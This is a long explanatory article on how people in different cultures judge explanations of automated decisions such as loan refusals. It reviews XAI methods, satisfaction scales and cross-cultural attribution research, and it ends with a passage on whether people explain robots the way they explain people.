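# Cross-Cultural Variation in What People Accept as a Satisfying Explanation of a Machine Decision

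## What makes an explanation of a machine decision satisfying?

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods for explaining to people why an AI system gave a particular output. Many of these methods were first built to help engineers find faults in their models. Lenders, employers and public agencies now use automated systems to make decisions about individuals, so the audience for explanations now includes people whose applications were rejected. Laws in many countries give these people some right to an explanation. What they would accept as a good explanation is partly a psychological question, and most of the evidence on it comes from participants in Western countries.

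*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank's automated system turns her down. The bank could explain the refusal in at least five ways. The counterfactual below follows the paper, and the other wordings are illustrations.

| Type of explanation | What the bank might tell her |
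|---|---|
| Feature weights | Your account balance counted heavily against you. Your income counted slightly in your favour, and your age made almost no difference. |
| Counterfactual | If your balance had been $14,000, you would have received the loan. |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier applicants close to you in age, income and balance also received refusals. |
| Rule applied | We refuse applicants who have less than $14,000 in their account and earn less than $60,000. |
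| Purpose of the check | We look at savings so that we do not lend to people who could not keep up repayments if their income fell. |

Methods such as SHAP produce feature weights by giving each piece of information about the applicant a signed number that shows how far it moved the output towards approval or refusal. Software finds a counterfactual by searching for a profile close to the real one that would have received the other decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which introduced the idea to XAI, gave the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. It also recommended offering several different counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most helpful to know. For example, someone who cannot raise her income may still be able to borrow less.

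Software usually finds similar cases by looking up near neighbours. In a loan experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), the software picked the three past applications closest to the current one and highlighted the details that differed. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) argues that an engineer may learn something from hearing that person A resembled person B, but that A learns very little.

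Some systems are lists of rules, so the bank can quote the one that applied. For more complex models, a method called Anchors derives an if-then rule that matches the model's output in nearly all the cases the rule covers (Cau and Spano set the threshold at 95 per cent). Nobody at the bank wrote this rule, which summarises the model's behaviour. Someone at the bank does have to supply the purpose of the check, because no algorithm can compute it from the model. The purpose tells people what the system achieves, which *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists among the questions that prompt people to seek explanations.

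Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, separate transparent models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly, from post-hoc methods, which reconstruct the reasons for an opaque model's output. Their distinction between internalist and externalist explanations bears more closely on culture. Internalist explanations cite states inside the agent or model, such as beliefs, confidence or feature weights, while externalist explanations cite things outside it, such as rules, roles, norms or circumstances. In one of their internalist examples, a system reports that it is confident in its answer because of similar past cases. The externalist version is that the answer will be correct because the system's task is to find the most likely result from those cases. In the loan example, the feature weights are internalist, while the bank's rule and the purpose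 of the check are externalist. The counterfactual is hard to classify because it depends on how the model behaves, yet the 2017 proposal presented it as a statement about the external facts on which the decision depended.

### Satisfaction, understanding, trust and faithfulness

Explanation satisfaction is the degree to which a person feels that an explanation is sufficient. Understanding is whether she grasps how the decision was made. Trust is her willingness to rely on the system, or on the bank that runs it. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what produced the decision, which she cannot judge from the explanation alone.

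Studies often treat these as the same thing, and understanding is the easiest to confuse with satisfaction because people can feel that they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, therefore separates subjective understanding, which researchers measure by questionnaire, from objective understanding, which they test with a task such as predicting the system's next decision. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, cited in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who had read explanations felt that they understood a model but then predicted its decisions poorly.

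Günther and colleagues show how this could happen to the loan applicant. She is told that she needs $14,000, and reasons that if her salary rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The counterfactual is correct, and she may well be satisfied with it. But she has assumed that being two years older, earning more and saving more than $14,000 will not hurt her application. With a complex model, such as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined), any of these assumptions may be false, and she could not tell from the explanation.

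An explanation can also satisfy people while misdescribing the decision. How convincing an explanation is to people is usually called its plausibility, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where legal consequences follow. In credit, developers now propose using language models to turn feature weights into readable prose. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and gave a small language model the four factors that mattered most in each decision. In one case they audited, the text read well but presented three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the weights had them lowering it.

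One audited case from a small model is little evidence of how common the fault is. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared several language models on four datasets and found the same kind of error, most often on German credit records. In 86 per cent of the direction errors, the text cited a factor that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. Some of the credit errors involved details that sound damaging, such as having no known savings, but that the scoring model had treated as favourable. A reader cannot catch these errors by judging whether the explanation sounds reasonable, because they tend to match what she would expect to hear.

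Both studies used the feature weights as their standard, but these weights are approximations. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and a rival method, LIME, identified largely the same factors as important in their model but ranked them differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions.

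An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being accurate but unhelpful, when a decision has several independent grounds. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) describes a family in the United States that is told, correctly, that it was refused public housing because its assets exceed $100,000. The family also owns a suitable home, which is a separate bar, so it will be refused again if it reduces its assets and reapplies. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar examined, addressing a single ground could almost never reverse a refusal that had two or more independent grounds. The loan applicant would be in the same position if the bank had also refused her for changing jobs in the past year but mentioned only her balance.

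A clear explanation can still be unsatisfying. The applicant could understand the bank's rule perfectly, use it to predict what will happen to her neighbour, and still think it a poor way to treat people. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how just people found algorithmic decisions in different scenarios, and recorded complaints of this kind about arbitrariness, over-generalisation and indignity. They also found that the style of explanation affected how just the decisions seemed mainly when the same person saw several styles. Much of the apparent preference for one type of explanation may therefore emerge only when people can compare several, whereas a refused applicant normally receives only one letter.

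Trust differs from the other three because more of it is not always better. Hoffman and colleagues observe that mistrust can be as justified as trust. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term trust calibration for the balance between how much people trust a system and how much trust it deserves. If a faithful explanation reveals that the bank's model relies on something foolish, the applicant ought to trust the model less.

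### How researchers measure satisfaction

A large part of the XAI literature evaluates explanations through questionnaires and interviews about user satisfaction, according to a review by Lopes and colleagues cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). A standard instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. It consists of eight statements, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The right-hand column below is an interpretation and is not part of the scale.

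| | Statement, in shortened form | What it seems to tap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the explanation, I understand how the system works | Felt understanding |
| 2 | The explanation is satisfying | Satisfaction |
| 3 | It is detailed enough | Satisfaction |
| 4 | It seems complete | Satisfaction |
| 5 | It tells me how to use the system | Usefulness |
| 6 | It is useful to my goals | Usefulness |
| 7 | It shows me how accurate the system is | Perceived accuracy |
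| 8 | It helps me judge when to trust the system and when not to | Trust |

Only three of the eight statements concern sufficiency in the strict sense. Hoffman and colleagues chose this mixture deliberately, because they define satisfaction more broadly, as how far users feel that they understand the system or process. They also had in mind someone who works with a tool. The fifth statement makes little sense to a loan applicant, because the bank, not the applicant, uses the credit model.

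The evidence behind the scale is modest. Hoffman and colleagues drew the items from earlier research and asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, whether each was essential. They dropped a ninth item, on irrelevant details, which many had found confusing. Answers to the items were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86). To test whether good explanations scored higher than bad ones, the researchers had eight students and junior researchers use the scale to rate explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large gap that just missed statistical significance. Eight five-point items can total at most 40, so this trial must have used a different version or scoring method.

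Later studies have altered the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) kept the five response points and slightly reworded the items, while *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used closely matching items with seven response points and called the result an explainability scale. Newen and colleagues gave the scale to German speakers, and comparing scores between languages raises further difficulties.

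People who fill in such a form may not separate satisfaction from the other qualities it asks about. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two ways of explaining why software had judged a product review to be fake. Ratings of satisfaction correlated at about 0.99 with ratings of understandability and at about 0.95 with ratings of trust. Only ratings of mental effort were distinct, so respondents were in effect giving one overall judgment under several names. Asking them to choose between two formats may have increased the overlap, but *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), a study of ratings in 30 scenarios, also found that satisfaction correlated with ratings of trust, completeness and the feasibility of the suggested change. If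 satisfaction scores differ between two countries, the reason may therefore be, for example, that people in one of them trust banks more.

People may make better decisions with explanations they find harder to understand. In Cau and Spano's experiment, 288 people acted as lenders and decided on loan applications with different kinds of help. Those who saw counterfactuals found the explanations harder to understand than those who saw feature weights did. An exploratory analysis linked counterfactuals to more correct decisions, but this evidence is tentative because no type of explanation improved accuracy by the researchers' preset standard in the planned analysis. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of Hoffman and colleagues' paper, treats satisfaction, the user's mental model, trust and joint performance as separate things to assess.

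### Culture, country and WEIRD samples

Cau and Spano recruited people with high English proficiency, and Newen and colleagues recruited people fluent in German. Neither study compared cultures. This is typical of research on human behaviour, which draws heavily on Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations. Peters and Carman put these populations at 12 per cent of the world's people.

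Researchers in this field usually define culture as the attitudes, values, beliefs and behaviours that a group shares and passes from one generation to the next, but they nearly always record only a country. Peters and Carman also relied on country or region when they reviewed XAI user studies, because the papers typically contained no other clue to culture. Direct measures exist, but the best-known questionnaire, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, originally had 126 questions, and critics say his theory over-generalises. Using country also has some support, as one analysis that Peters and Carman cite found that groupings such as ethnicity explained little beyond what nation already captured.

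Country is an imperfect measure of culture because people within a country differ widely and many live in a country other than the one that shaped them. A label like "non-WEIRD" also groups together societies that may have nothing in common except being left out of the samples. Peters and Carman suggest that researchers record nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and the relevant cultural values separately, then test which best predicts how people respond. If a study records only country, a difference between two countries might reflect their banks, laws or schooling as much as what psychologists call culture.

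Do people in different cultures find different explanations of machine decisions satisfying, and if so, should that change what lawmakers and designers require? The first question is empirical. Peters and Carman infer from studies of how people explain one another's behaviour that many users in collectivist cultures, where people tend to see the self as bound up with others, may prefer externalist explanations. They offered this as a hypothesis about machines, since none of the 206 user studies they reviewed had compared reactions to externalist and internalist explanations.

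The second part would remain open even if the hypothesis proved right, because it depends on what explanations are for. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) wanted explanations so they could catch errors, expose discrimination and learn what to do differently, and some saw them as a mark of respect. Suppose applicants in one country were most satisfied to hear the purpose of the savings check. A bank that told them only that would satisfy them, but they could not tell whether it had their balance wrong.

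## Do people in different cultures explain behaviour and events differently?

Peters and Carman based their hypothesis about machines on research into how people explain one another's behaviour. If a driver runs a red light, one onlooker might explain it by his character and call him reckless (a dispositional attribution), while another might explain it by his circumstances and guess that he is rushing someone to hospital (a situational attribution). Psychologists have spent four decades testing whether the balance between the two differs across cultures, asking people about murders, cartoon fish, floating wood and a financial crisis. The studies described here did not ask about decisions made by machines, so any conclusion about a machine refusing a loan is an inference.

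### Character and circumstances

In an influential early comparison, the psychologist Joan Miller (1984) asked American and Hindu Indian adults and children aged eight, eleven and fifteen to explain helpful and deviant acts. Americans mostly cited traits such as recklessness or kindness, according to *Culture and Systems of Thought*, a review by Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001). Indians explained comparable behaviour by social roles, obligations, the physical environment and other features of the context. The difference appeared among older participants but not among young children. Miller concluded that the difference comes from learning a society's idea of what a person is while growing up, not from how people perceive or process what they see. The age pattern fits that account, but it could also come from schooling or from learning which reasons adults accept.

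In the first of three studies from 1994, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng showed American and Chinese students animations in which either fish or geometric shapes moved in relation to one another. As Bender, Beller and Medin (2017) describe the task in *Causal Cognition and Culture*, participants rated how far each movement seemed due to internal causes, such as the fish's intention to move or the air pressure inside a ball, and to external causes, such as other fish guiding it or a person kicking the ball. Americans rated internal causes higher than the Chinese did for the fish animations. For the shapes, the two groups did not differ, and both concentrated on external causes. Morris and Peng inferred that culture affects how people explain social behaviour but not how they explain physical events.

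Their second study compared reports of the same crimes in English-language and Chinese-language newspapers. American reporters explained mass murders almost entirely by the killer's mental instability and other bad qualities, while Chinese reporters speculated about his circumstances and about society. In the third study, survey respondents judged the causes of recent murders. Chinese and American respondents weighed character and situation differently, and disagreed about whether a different situation would have prevented the killings. A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal also involves judging whether different circumstances would have changed the outcome.

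Newspaper articles are useful evidence because journalists don't write them for psychology studies. Lee, Hallahan and Herzog found a similar contrast in 1996 on the sports pages, where editorial writers in Hong Kong stressed the context of a result, while American writers stressed the qualities of individual players. But journalists follow the conventions of their trade, and their readers may not explain events in the same way.

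A disposition can belong to a group as well as a person. Nisbett and colleagues cite work by Menon and others on how people explain events such as scandals in organisations. When East Asians gave dispositional explanations, they were more likely than Americans to refer to the character of a group. Someone who blames a scandal on a careless company is explaining it by character, but a researcher looking only for individual traits could easily classify the answer as an explanation by circumstances.

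### Correspondence bias

People often infer a trait or attitude from behaviour even when the situation is enough to explain it. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. In a classic 1967 study by Jones and Harris, participants read a student essay for or against Castro's Cuba. Even participants who were told that the writer had no choice of side judged writers of favourable essays to be more sympathetic to Castro than writers of hostile ones.

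After the early comparisons with Asia, some psychologists concluded that the error does not occur in India, China and Japan, a view stated in *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a paper in a US National Academies volume on ageing research. Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1998 with 202 students at the University of Michigan and a group at Sogang University in Seoul. Participants read an essay for or against capital punishment and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour). The mean ratings below come from Carleton College's *Choi & Nisbett (1998)*, a summary for students, and the gaps are calculated from them.

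| | Writer chose the side | Writer had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, essay in favour | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Americans, essay against | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| **Gap** | **38.8** | **37.0** |
| Koreans, essay in favour | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Koreans, essay against | 17.4 | 26.2 |
| **Gap** | **42.2** | **29.2** |

If readers had fully accounted for the lack of choice, they would have rated the two writers about the same, and the gap in the right-hand column would be close to zero. Americans barely adjusted. Koreans adjusted by 13 points but still saw a 29-point difference between people who had done as they were told. *The Fundamental Fundamental Attribution Error* (Krull and colleagues, 1999) similarly found correspondence bias in both Chinese and American participants.

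Choi and Nisbett added another condition, in which participants first had to write an essay on a side they had not chosen. The Americans then drew conclusions about the other writer as strong as before, but the Koreans' conclusions became much less extreme. Having felt the pressure of the situation themselves, the Koreans allowed for it in someone else. Masuda and Kitayama found a similar sensitivity in Japan.

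Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) reviewed this evidence and argued for a more careful version of the claim. East Asians think in terms of dispositions, as people in most cultures seem to, but they tend to see character as easier to change. They differ from Westerners mainly in giving more weight to the situation, and they show less correspondence bias only when the constraints on behaviour are salient. On this account, someone in Seoul would probably accept an explanation that cites character, but find it incomplete if it left out circumstances she knew about.

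Correspondence bias itself has replicated well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychological findings around the world. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that each was tested in more than 60 laboratories, with a median sample of 7,021 people, compared with 112 in the original studies. In the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated*, one of the project's leaders said that only half of the findings had received support. Correspondence bias was one of the supported findings.

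FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful replication of a study by Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama. The original study was about cultural variation in correspondence bias, but the replication counted as a success because participants again inferred the writer's attitude from the essay. That shows that the bias is widespread, but not whether it is equally strong everywhere. Miyamoto and Kitayama stressed this point in a commentary listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report*. The commentary's title describes cultural differences in the bias as "systematic and multifaceted".

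*Many Labs 2* looked for cultural differences across all its findings and concluded that results depended more on the effect under study than on who took part. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, dispute this. They object to the choice of studies and sites, the use of country as a stand-in for culture, and samples that were mostly WEIRD even outside the West. They have a stake in the matter, since the three researchers who coined the term WEIRD are among them. But their complaint about samples is hard to dismiss, because university students in Lagos or Lima may resemble students in Leeds more than they resemble their own grandparents.

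### Analytic and holistic cognitive style

Nisbett and colleagues proposed that people in East Asia give more weight to circumstances as part of a broader way of thinking. People with an analytic cognitive style detach an object from its surroundings, categorise it by its properties, and use rules about the category to explain what it does. People with a holistic style attend to the whole field and explain events by the relations between the object and its surroundings. Nisbett and colleagues argued that someone with many roles and obligations has to watch other people closely, and that this habit of attention spreads to the physical world and then to beliefs about causes. They traced the holistic style back to ancient China and the analytic style to ancient Greece, but experiments on modern students cannot test that history.

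Some of the evidence concerns attention. When Japanese and American participants described animated underwater scenes, they mentioned details of the main fish equally often, but the Japanese made about 70 per cent more statements about the background. Other experiments are more directly about explanation. In one, Koreans, Asian Americans and European Americans read a detective story and a long list of facts, then marked the facts that were irrelevant to solving the mystery. The Koreans ruled out far fewer than the European Americans did, with Asian Americans in between.

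In another experiment, participants heard about a kind and religious student who was late to give a sermon and passed a man asking for help. Koreans and Americans who did not know the outcome both put the chance that he would stop at about 80 per cent. Other participants learned that he had not stopped, and said what they would have predicted. Americans still said about 80 per cent and were very surprised, while Koreans said about 50 per cent and were not. Nisbett and colleagues suggest that people who consider many possible causes can find a reason for almost any outcome, which makes them less surprised and perhaps less curious. If so, considering many causes could make people want a fuller explanation but also accept more readily whatever explanation they get.

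The theory also predicts a difference in how people use rules. When participants were asked which of two groups an object was most like, most European Americans picked the group whose members all shared one feature with it, such as a curved stem, while most East Asians picked the group it resembled most overall. *Many Labs 2* included a version of this experiment, which was one of only three of its 28 experiments whose results varied significantly with how WEIRD the samples were.

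A general habit of thought should also affect explanations of physical events, but Morris and Peng had found no cultural difference in those. Later studies had mixed results. Nisbett and colleagues cite one in which Chinese participants referred to the surroundings more than Americans did when an event was ambiguous, such as one that seemed to involve magnetism or the flow of water. For levers and colliding billiard balls, the two groups' explanations were almost identical. Peng and Knowles (2003), whom Bender and colleagues discuss, showed participants eight physical events and found that the Chinese named more external causes for three of them. One of the three was a simple collision, a kind of event the groups had previously explained alike. Peng and Knowles's second study suggested that physics lessons remove the difference. Researchers could therefore miss a cultural difference in the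 wider population by sampling educated people, or mistake a difference in schooling for a cultural one.

Nisbett and colleagues drew mostly on their own recent research, much of it on students. They also warned that most of their Westerners were Americans, who may differ from East Asians more than Europeans do. Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of countries in *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*. They preregistered their design (recorded it before collecting the data) and gave simple perceptual tasks to 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. The University of the Philippines headed its account of the results *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking*. The study also found no clear proof that Eastern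 respondents favour holistic thinking.

This is strong evidence against dividing the world into analytic and holistic halves. It is weaker evidence against the original comparisons, because the 11 countries did not include the United States, Japan, South Korea or mainland China. The tasks also measured perception, and people who see a scene the same way could still disagree about why something in it happened.

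### Simple and complex explanations

If people in some cultures consider more causes relevant, they might be happier with explanations that include more causes. Klein, Rasmussen and colleagues (2014) tested such preferences directly in *Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events*. One of those colleagues, Robert Hoffman, later developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Unusually for this literature, participants judged explanations that someone else had written, as a refused applicant does, instead of producing their own.

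The researchers distinguished explanations that give a single cause, those that list several causes, and those that show how several causes interacted. In three experiments, college students assessed explanations of the American economic collapse of 2007 to 2008 and the sudden success of the US military in Iraq in 2007, with particular purposes or audiences in mind. For the economic collapse, a single-cause explanation might blame reckless mortgage lending. A list might add weak regulation and falling house prices. An explanation showing how causes interacted might describe how easy loans pushed up prices until borrowers could no longer refinance.

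Participants preferred simple explanations for less sophisticated audiences. Malaysian students of Chinese ethnicity preferred complex explanations more than American students did. Students who could compare simple and complex versions tended to choose the complex one. But without that comparison, the preference for simple explanations grew, and the difference between Malaysians and Americans disappeared.

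This cultural difference seems to depend on people comparing explanations, as did the effects of explanation style that Binns and colleagues measured. It may therefore matter little to a refused applicant who sees only one explanation, and more where a system lets people choose between a short explanation and a longer one.

The design is also limited because both events were American, so the two groups probably differed in how much they knew and cared about them. Even leaving culture aside, psychologists disagree about whether simple or complex explanations are more satisfying, as Lim (2018) describes in *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?*

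### Does culture cause the difference?

Differences between American and Chinese explanations may not be caused by culture, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to cultures to find out. Cultural priming studies tried to approximate random assignment by taking people who knew two cultures well and reminding them of one.

Hong Kong, which Britain governed for more than 150 years, seemed an ideal place to test whether cultural images affect how people explain behaviour. In 1997 Hong, Chiu and Kung showed each student there eight pictures, either of American icons such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, of Chinese icons such as the Great Wall and a dragon, or of neutral subjects. The students then saw a picture of one fish swimming in front of others. On a 12-point scale, they rated whether the others were chasing it (an external cause) or it was leading them (an internal cause).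 The average rating was 7.22 after American pictures, 6.74 after neutral pictures and 6.28 after Chinese pictures. In a further experiment, students explained the scene in their own words, and 84 per cent of the explanations were internal after American pictures, compared with 52 per cent after Chinese ones.

In *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) tried to reproduce these results in six preregistered experiments with 2,671 people. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the Chinese pictures changed confidence in the internal explanation compared with the American or Western pictures. The theory predicts negative numbers.

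| Experiment | Participants | Main features | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1997) | Students | Classroom | −0.38 |
| 1 | 369 students | Original pictures, in English | −0.07 |
| 2 | 434 students | Updated pictures, choice of language | +0.29 |
| 3 | 330 adults aged 30 or over | People who grew up closer to British rule | −0.10 |
| 4 | 565 adults aged 18 to 39 | Leading fish in a different colour from the rest | −0.08 |
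| 5 | 451 people aged 18 to 25 | As in 4, in English only | +0.17 |
| 6 | 522 adults aged 18 to 65 | As in 4, in Chinese only | 0.00 |

The combined effect was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. It was also 0.04 for explanations in participants' own words, compared with −0.72 in the original study. In the second experiment, the Chinese pictures significantly raised confidence in the internal explanation, the opposite of the prediction. The change of colour in the fourth experiment should have made a priming effect easier to find, because Hong and colleagues had reported in 2003 that priming worked only when the leading fish stood out from the group.

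Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales doubt that the original finding was a false positive, since other researchers later reported priming effects in Hong Kong. They think it more likely that the city has changed. Between 1997 and 2021, the share of residents aged 18 to 29 who identified as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6 to 8.1 per cent. They call this explanation speculative, and acknowledge that some of the pictures may no longer bring either culture to mind. A false positive would also fit the data. The original samples were relatively small, and large effects reported by small studies often shrink in replications. Several of the later supporting studies measured something other than attribution, such as self-esteem.

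On either reading, priming is no longer dependable evidence that bringing a culture to mind changes how people explain behaviour. This does not affect the evidence for differences between countries, because all six experiments compared residents of Hong Kong with one another. The Indians and Americans in Miller's study gave different explanations, but nobody can say with confidence how much of the difference is due to culture.

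Such findings may also not last. In all six experiments, people were more confident in the internal explanation than Hong Kong students had been in 1997. In the first, at least 84 per cent of explanations were internal, whichever pictures the students had seen. A redrawn picture of the fish may account for part of the rise in the first three experiments. If the rest reflects a real change in outlook, attribution habits can shift within a generation, and studies from the 1990s are a poor guide to what people in the same city would say today.

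Some researchers attribute these differences to present social conditions rather than inherited ideas. In an undergraduate thesis, *Cultural Variation in Causal Attribution as an Adaptive Strategy*, Bunting (2017) examines how easily people can leave relationships and form new ones. American participants saw more of this freedom around them than Japanese participants did, and they made more dispositional attributions. Bunting argues that character matters more to people who can choose their associates. She then used priming to test the causal link, but priming is a weak basis for that claim after the failures in Hong Kong.

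Bunting also describes a better-known experiment in which Japanese participants who chose a pen in front of the experimenter were more likely than Americans to take a common colour over a unique one. When they chose in private, they took the unique pen as often as Americans did. Similarly, what people say about an explanation may depend on who is asking.

### Beyond East Asia and North America

Evidence from other regions fits the East–West contrast poorly. Bender and colleagues describe a study that asked participants in Germany, Tonga and China why wood floats on water. Germans tended to credit the wood, an internal cause, while Tongans tended to credit the water, an external one. If Chinese people explain events by their surroundings, the Chinese participants should have favoured the water, but they had no clear preference. The floating material also mattered to the German and Chinese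 participants, who considered the water's ability to hold things up when the object was solid but not when it was oil. Tongans did not make this distinction.

In some places, people hesitate to explain behaviour by mental states. Samoans and Quechua speakers in Peru tend to be reluctant to guess what others think, feel or intend, especially when asked why someone acted as they did. Anthropologists call this the opacity of other minds. Where this attitude is common, people may hold a wrongdoer responsible even after accepting that the harm was an accident, because they care more about the effects of an act than the intention behind it. They would object to an explanation based on mental states on the grounds that nobody can know them, rather than because they think circumstances matter more.

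People can also accept one explanation and still want another. In 1937 the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa explained the collapse of a granary on the people sitting beneath it. They had a natural explanation for why the granary fell, but they invoked witchcraft to explain why it fell on those people at that moment.

Such differences also exist within countries. Researchers asked hunters in rural Wisconsin whether porcupines help or hurt the forest. The European-American hunters all said that porcupines hurt it because they kill trees by stripping their bark. Menominee hunters, who are Native American, agreed that porcupines kill trees this way, but were more likely to say that everything has a role to play. A significant minority of them said that porcupines help the forest, because dead trees let in light, which encourages undergrowth that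 keeps moisture in the ground.

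## Do cultural differences carry over to explanations given by machines?

The students in Seoul and the hunters in Wisconsin were explaining people and animals, not software. Peters and Carman argue that similar habits could shape how people respond when a machine explains its own output. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the explanations that XAI systems offer to lay users are internalist.
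2. Designers favour this type partly because they assume that people everywhere explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and other inner states.
3. Many people in collectivist cultures explain behaviour more by norms, roles and circumstances.
4. People bring the same expectations to a machine as to a person.
5. Many users in collectivist cultures may therefore find internalist explanations unsatisfying and trust them less.

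Peters and Carman base their claim about XAI systems on their review of 206 user studies. Of these, 183 tested internalist explanations, and only seven considered external factors such as social rules, context or social functions. The review covers work up to July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Language models can now phrase an explanation in almost any way, so the balance may have shifted. Peters and Carman accept that engineers need internalist explanations to find faults in a model, but their concern is with lay users.

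The claim about collectivist cultures relies on attribution research of the kind Joan Miller did in India. In one example, a nurse helps a patient. An observer with an externalist focus would say that looking after patients is a nurse's role, without mentioning what she wants or believes. But the research supports a weaker claim than the argument requires. If East Asians also explain behaviour by character, as Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan concluded, they may want external reasons as well as internal ones, not instead of them.

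Peters and Carman warn that sorting people into individualist and collectivist cultures can stereotype them. They suggest that researchers ask when people from a given background are satisfied with one type of explanation, and whether that depends on the application.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from people to machines. Participants in the attribution studies did not judge machines, and software differs from a person in ways that could matter, since it is designed for a purpose and may have no beliefs to report.

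### Internalist and externalist wordings

Peters and Carman took four internalist explanations from published user studies and wrote an externalist counterpart for each. The table shows two of the pairs, paraphrased.

| System | Internalist | Externalist |
|---|---|---|
| Wiski, which recommends exercises | Wiski thinks this exercise is right for someone at your level. | For most other users at your level, this exercise was a good match. |
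| ShapeBot, which classifies what it is shown | ShapeBot knows what this is because it realises that certain features are present. | ShapeBot gives this answer because its task is to do so when those features are present. |

AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), an account of the research for general readers, gives the example of a system that diagnoses flu. The system could explain a diagnosis by listing the patient's symptoms and referring to the diagnostic criteria in its training. The article compares this with explaining why a driver stopped at a traffic light by citing the rules of the road.

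These pairs would make a poor experiment as they stand, because each changes two things at once. The internalist versions use mental verbs such as "thinks", "knows" and "realises", and the externalist versions drop them. The second Wiski message also includes information about what happened to other users, which the first lacks. Someone who preferred the second message might like that information, or might dislike messages that describe software as thinking.

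A better test would vary the verb and the type of reason separately. The loan applicant could receive any of these four messages:

| | Without a mental verb | With a mental verb |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature weights** | Your balance lowered your score more than anything else did. | The system thinks your balance matters more than anything else. |
| **Rule** | The bank refuses applicants with your balance and income. | The system knows that the bank refuses applicants with your balance and income. |

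It is also hard to say which explanations count as internalist. Feature weights are internalist by Peters and Carman's definition, but a message about the applicant's balance also names a circumstance the model responded to. If a human loan officer had refused her and said "her balance was low", a psychologist would probably code the remark as situational, because it explains the officer's behaviour by something other than his character. Someone who attends closely to circumstances might therefore accept feature weights if the bank put them in ordinary language.

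### Do people explain machines as they explain people?

Research on how people explain one another would have little bearing on XAI if people thought of machines in purely mechanical terms. Kopecka and Such (2025) tested whether they do in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, using household robots. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: a Toyota machine that looks little like a person, a small humanoid called Nao, or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Participants read descriptions of ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanations they would expect it to give.

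Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, desire, feel or choose. The share of anthropomorphic explanations was 64 per cent for the Toyota robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. Nearly all of these involved thinking, perceiving or desiring, and participants hardly ever mentioned feelings or choices.

People seem to carry some of their habits over to robots, but the figures depend on a broad definition of anthropomorphism. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because the robot must have wanted that result. Neither phrase mentions a mental state. Peters and Carman could reasonably call the fridge explanation externalist, because it cites a circumstance. The same sentence could therefore be evidence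 either that people treat robots like persons or that they look outside the robot for causes.

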